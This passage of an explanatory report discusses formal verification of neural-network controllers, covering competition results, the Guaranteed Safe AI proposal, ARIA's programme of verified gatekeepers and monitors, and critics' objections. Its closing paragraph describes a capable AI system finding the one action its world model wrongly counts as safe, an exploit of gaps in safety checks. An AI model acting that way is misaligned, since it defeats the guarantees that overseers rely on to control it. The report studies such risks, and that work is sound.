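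An annual competition compares these tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks. Some benchmarks come in several versions, making 23 tasks in all. At least one tool proved the property in 14 tasks, and tools found violations in another 7. For the remaining two, tools proved the property only for a smaller starting set. These are some of the results:

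| Task | What the network has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | keep a safe distance for 5 seconds | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor | climb to a given height and stay there | two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Navigation, ordinary training | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | two tools proved it, in 135 and 412 seconds |
| Navigation, robust training | the same | all four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
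| Pole on a cart | balance the pole at the middle of the rail | one tool proved it, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | stay below a speed limit for 40 seconds | one tool proved it, for a smaller starting set |

The two navigation networks have the same size and task, but the researchers trained one on whole sets of states instead of single states, much like certified training for image classifiers. CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary network and about 2 seconds on the one trained on sets.

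The two hardest tasks involve many control steps or a narrow safety margin. The network that balances the pole acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds, so errors can grow over 500 steps. CORA succeeded only after reducing the range of each of the four starting values to 40%, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. In the docking task, the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The starting set also includes a state in which the spacecraft is only 0.007 m/s below the limit, so even a small overestimate makes the proof fail. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of starting velocities, which removes that state.

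The specifications deserve as much scrutiny as the proofs. The proof for the cruise-control task is correct, but a controller that did nothing would also meet the specification. In this task, the car in front suddenly brakes, and the network's car, travelling at speed v, has to stay at least 10 + 1.4v metres behind it, which is 52 metres at 30 m/s. The cars start at least 79 metres apart, with the car in front moving slightly faster, so a car that ignored the braking and kept its speed would still be about 67 metres behind after 5 seconds.

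Another benchmark has the opposite fault, because no network could pass four of its eight tasks. It is a vertical counterpart of ACAS Xu in which an aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below and must never come within 100 feet of its height. Tools proved the property in three tasks and refuted it in five. In four of those five, the aircraft starts by descending at 25.5 feet per second or more. From some of the permitted starting points, it would come too close even if it pulled up at once with the greatest acceleration the benchmark allows. A violation also isn't a near-collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally throughout the test.

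The verdict can also depend on how one models the control loop. In one pendulum task, the network is supposed to act every 0.05 seconds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the property under that assumption. The tool immrax can only model a network that acts continuously, and the controller fails when modeled that way.

All the networks in the competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The set of solved tasks has hardly changed since 2025, although some tools have become faster. Verifiers that check a network on its own can handle much larger ones, so the loop is clearly a large part of the difficulty.

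### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for building on such methods comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 authors include Max Tegmark and two other well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want developers of powerful AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must, and they describe three components for producing them:

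- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The braking example has all three. Its world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on engine and brakes. Its specification is that the vehicle never hits the obstacle, and the proof by induction fills the role of the verifier. The world model is necessary because the specification is about an outcome, and nobody can tell from the output "accelerate at 2 m/s²" alone whether the vehicle will hit the obstacle.

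Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each component. For world models, the grades run from no model, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect and models audited by experts, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Specifications range from the impressions of human judges to a complete description of what people want. Verifiers have eleven grades, and only the top three give strong guarantees. The lowest of these three requires a figure for how many cases are not yet covered, so extensive testing without that figure doesn't qualify.

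Under this plan, the verifier can check what a large network produces instead of verifying its weights. A language model might propose a control program with a proof that the program is safe, and a small, trusted checker would accept or reject the proof. The model could then be any size, and nobody would have to understand it. AI already produces verified software this way, but here the proof would also have to cover the program's effects on the physical world.

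People are part of that world, and no one can predict them accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe under all of them. For example, a guard might be designed for a driver in front who can brake at any rate up to 8 m/s² at any moment. It then needs no prediction of what that driver will do, but the car behind has to keep a longer distance.

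For self-driving cars, they propose monitors that check the model's assumptions during the drive, and a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions. In the braking example, a monitor could measure the road's grip and switch to a guard that assumes braking at only 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, that guard would require about 84 metres instead of 54. This works if the monitor detects the wet road while the obstacle is still at least 84 metres away.

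They also argue that engineers can specify safety for a whole vehicle even if they cannot specify it for each part. "Do not hit anything" is indeed easier to formalise than "recognise every pedestrian", but the proof still needs some fact about recognition. One option is to combine different sensors. If a camera system and a radar each miss one obstacle in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss only one obstacle in 100 million. But heavy rain could affect both at once, and then the calculation no longer applies.

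Open-ended systems are much harder to verify. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, one would need a definition of harm and a model detailed enough to predict what happens when someone follows the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a simpler stand-in for harm may stop matching actual harm once a capable system optimises for it. They recommend starting with narrower guarantees, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted location.

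### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this plan since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple set up. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers".

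The programme has since changed considerably. ARIA abandoned a plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the purpose. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for that work has gone to tools for modelling and proof, and acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

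The first applications are now in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. This is a sensible choice because a firewall handles only messages, which engineers can describe exactly. But it also moves away from the original question, since a firewall can be verified without any neural network in it. Controllers for physical systems are still planned for later, including designs in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller are certified together. The programme ends in late 2027.

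Its most relevant idea for networks in a loop is the neural certificate. A certificate is a formula whose value can never change from safe to unsafe. In the braking example, d − v²/10 is one, because it starts at zero or above and no step the guard allows takes it below zero. For complicated systems nobody can find such a formula by hand, so researchers train a second network to provide one. A verifier then only has to check that one step from any safe state leads to another safe state, and induction covers any number of steps. This avoids the errors that build up over hundreds of rounds, but the verifier must now analyse two networks over all safe states at once.

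### What the critics object to

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on generated inputs, and says he likes formal verification. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that some of its supporters greatly overstate what it can do for AI.

He first complains that the weights of even a small language model are far beyond what verification tools can handle, and that proofs which treat rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model. The results for language models support the first point, but the second is too strong, because a proof with enough margin can still hold after rounding. Both objections are about networks and mostly don't apply to a guard or a check on outputs. The braking guard is a few lines of arithmetic, and adding a millimetre to the threshold could cover its rounding errors.

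He also objects that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann partly agrees, writing that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then examine carefully.

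Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world and that a model at least makes them explicit. Testing does rely on such beliefs, since even after testing a vehicle for a million miles, engineers have to assume that future roads will resemble the tested ones. But a road test has the advantage of using the actual brakes. If the engineers have wrongly assumed a deceleration of 5 m/s², a single test on a wet road can reveal the error, whereas a proof from that assumption cannot.

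They also propose including the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A guard that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks in an hour. With ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety for that hour is about 96%, far too low for a car. And ε has to come from measurement or judgement, because it can't be derived from the proof.

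Their third reply is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires that accurate models of the world be possible. This is less convincing, because a system needs to predict the results of only one plan to cause harm, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose. A world model inside a network also doesn't help the verifier if nobody can read it.

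DNA synthesis shows how much depends on the specification. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the larger proposal, had suggested in an earlier paper that synthesis machines should have to prove that what they make is safe. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean safe for humans, and estimated that such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. If "safe" means harmless to any human body in any circumstances, he is surely right that the proof is far out of reach. But a machine needs no model of the body to refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens. Engineers could prove that its software correctly compares each order with the list, although this would offer no protection against a pathogen that isn't on it.

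Supporters of provably safe AI argue that one can often prove a limit on a physical system without predicting its path, so a proof doesn't require the detailed simulation that some critics assume it does. If someone pulls a weight on a spring 10 centimetres from its resting point and lets go, conservation of energy implies that it will never move further out than that. The braking proof also works without predicting where the vehicle will be. Such limits are easiest to find in systems designed to have them, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want to build infrastructure that is easy to verify. Nobody knows of a quantity that would similarly limit an immune system or an election.

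Even with complete knowledge of the laws of physics, someone would still have to measure some facts. Dalrymple and colleagues note, for example, that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physics alone. Ammann adds that anyone who relies on a proof also needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them. Comparing files may be enough to check this for software, but for a machine someone has to inspect the hardware, and an owner who wants to cheat can alter it after the inspection.

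These objections apply to any program that acts in the world. A wet road can cause a proved braking program to fail whether it was written by hand or uses a neural network. Klein told Muehlhauser that even ordinary software that has been perfectly verified can still fail if a part overheats or the machine is destroyed. He added that verification is of little use in surroundings so random that even the best possible system would often fail.

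Perception is a mixed case. Nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian, and hand-written recognition software would have the same problem. But engineers use networks for perception because the task has no exact description, so in practice the problem arises mostly with networks.

AI has taken over much of the labour of proof for software, as Dalrymple and colleagues hoped. Critics doubted that it would help as much with modelling. Even in the competition on neural controllers, where the models are given, two of the specifications would have been worth correcting before anyone ran a verifier on them.

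Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is to a different proposal, to use AI only as a tool for writing verified software and never let it act by itself. He doubts that this would last, because someone can always ask the tool for the best next action, carry it out, and repeat. He also expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Proofs can't prevent either problem, since both depend on what people choose to build.

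Errors in a model become more serious when the system is good at planning. A network that drives a vehicle does not seek out wet roads, so the guard fails only by chance. A capable system pursuing a goal may find the one action that the model wrongly counts as safe, because that action scores higher on its objective. seL4 can contain hostile programs because its designers know every kind of request a program can make to the kernel, but an attacker can still use Rowhammer to flip bits that the model assumes do not change. A world model for an AI system that deals with people and markets would leave far more gaps to exploit.
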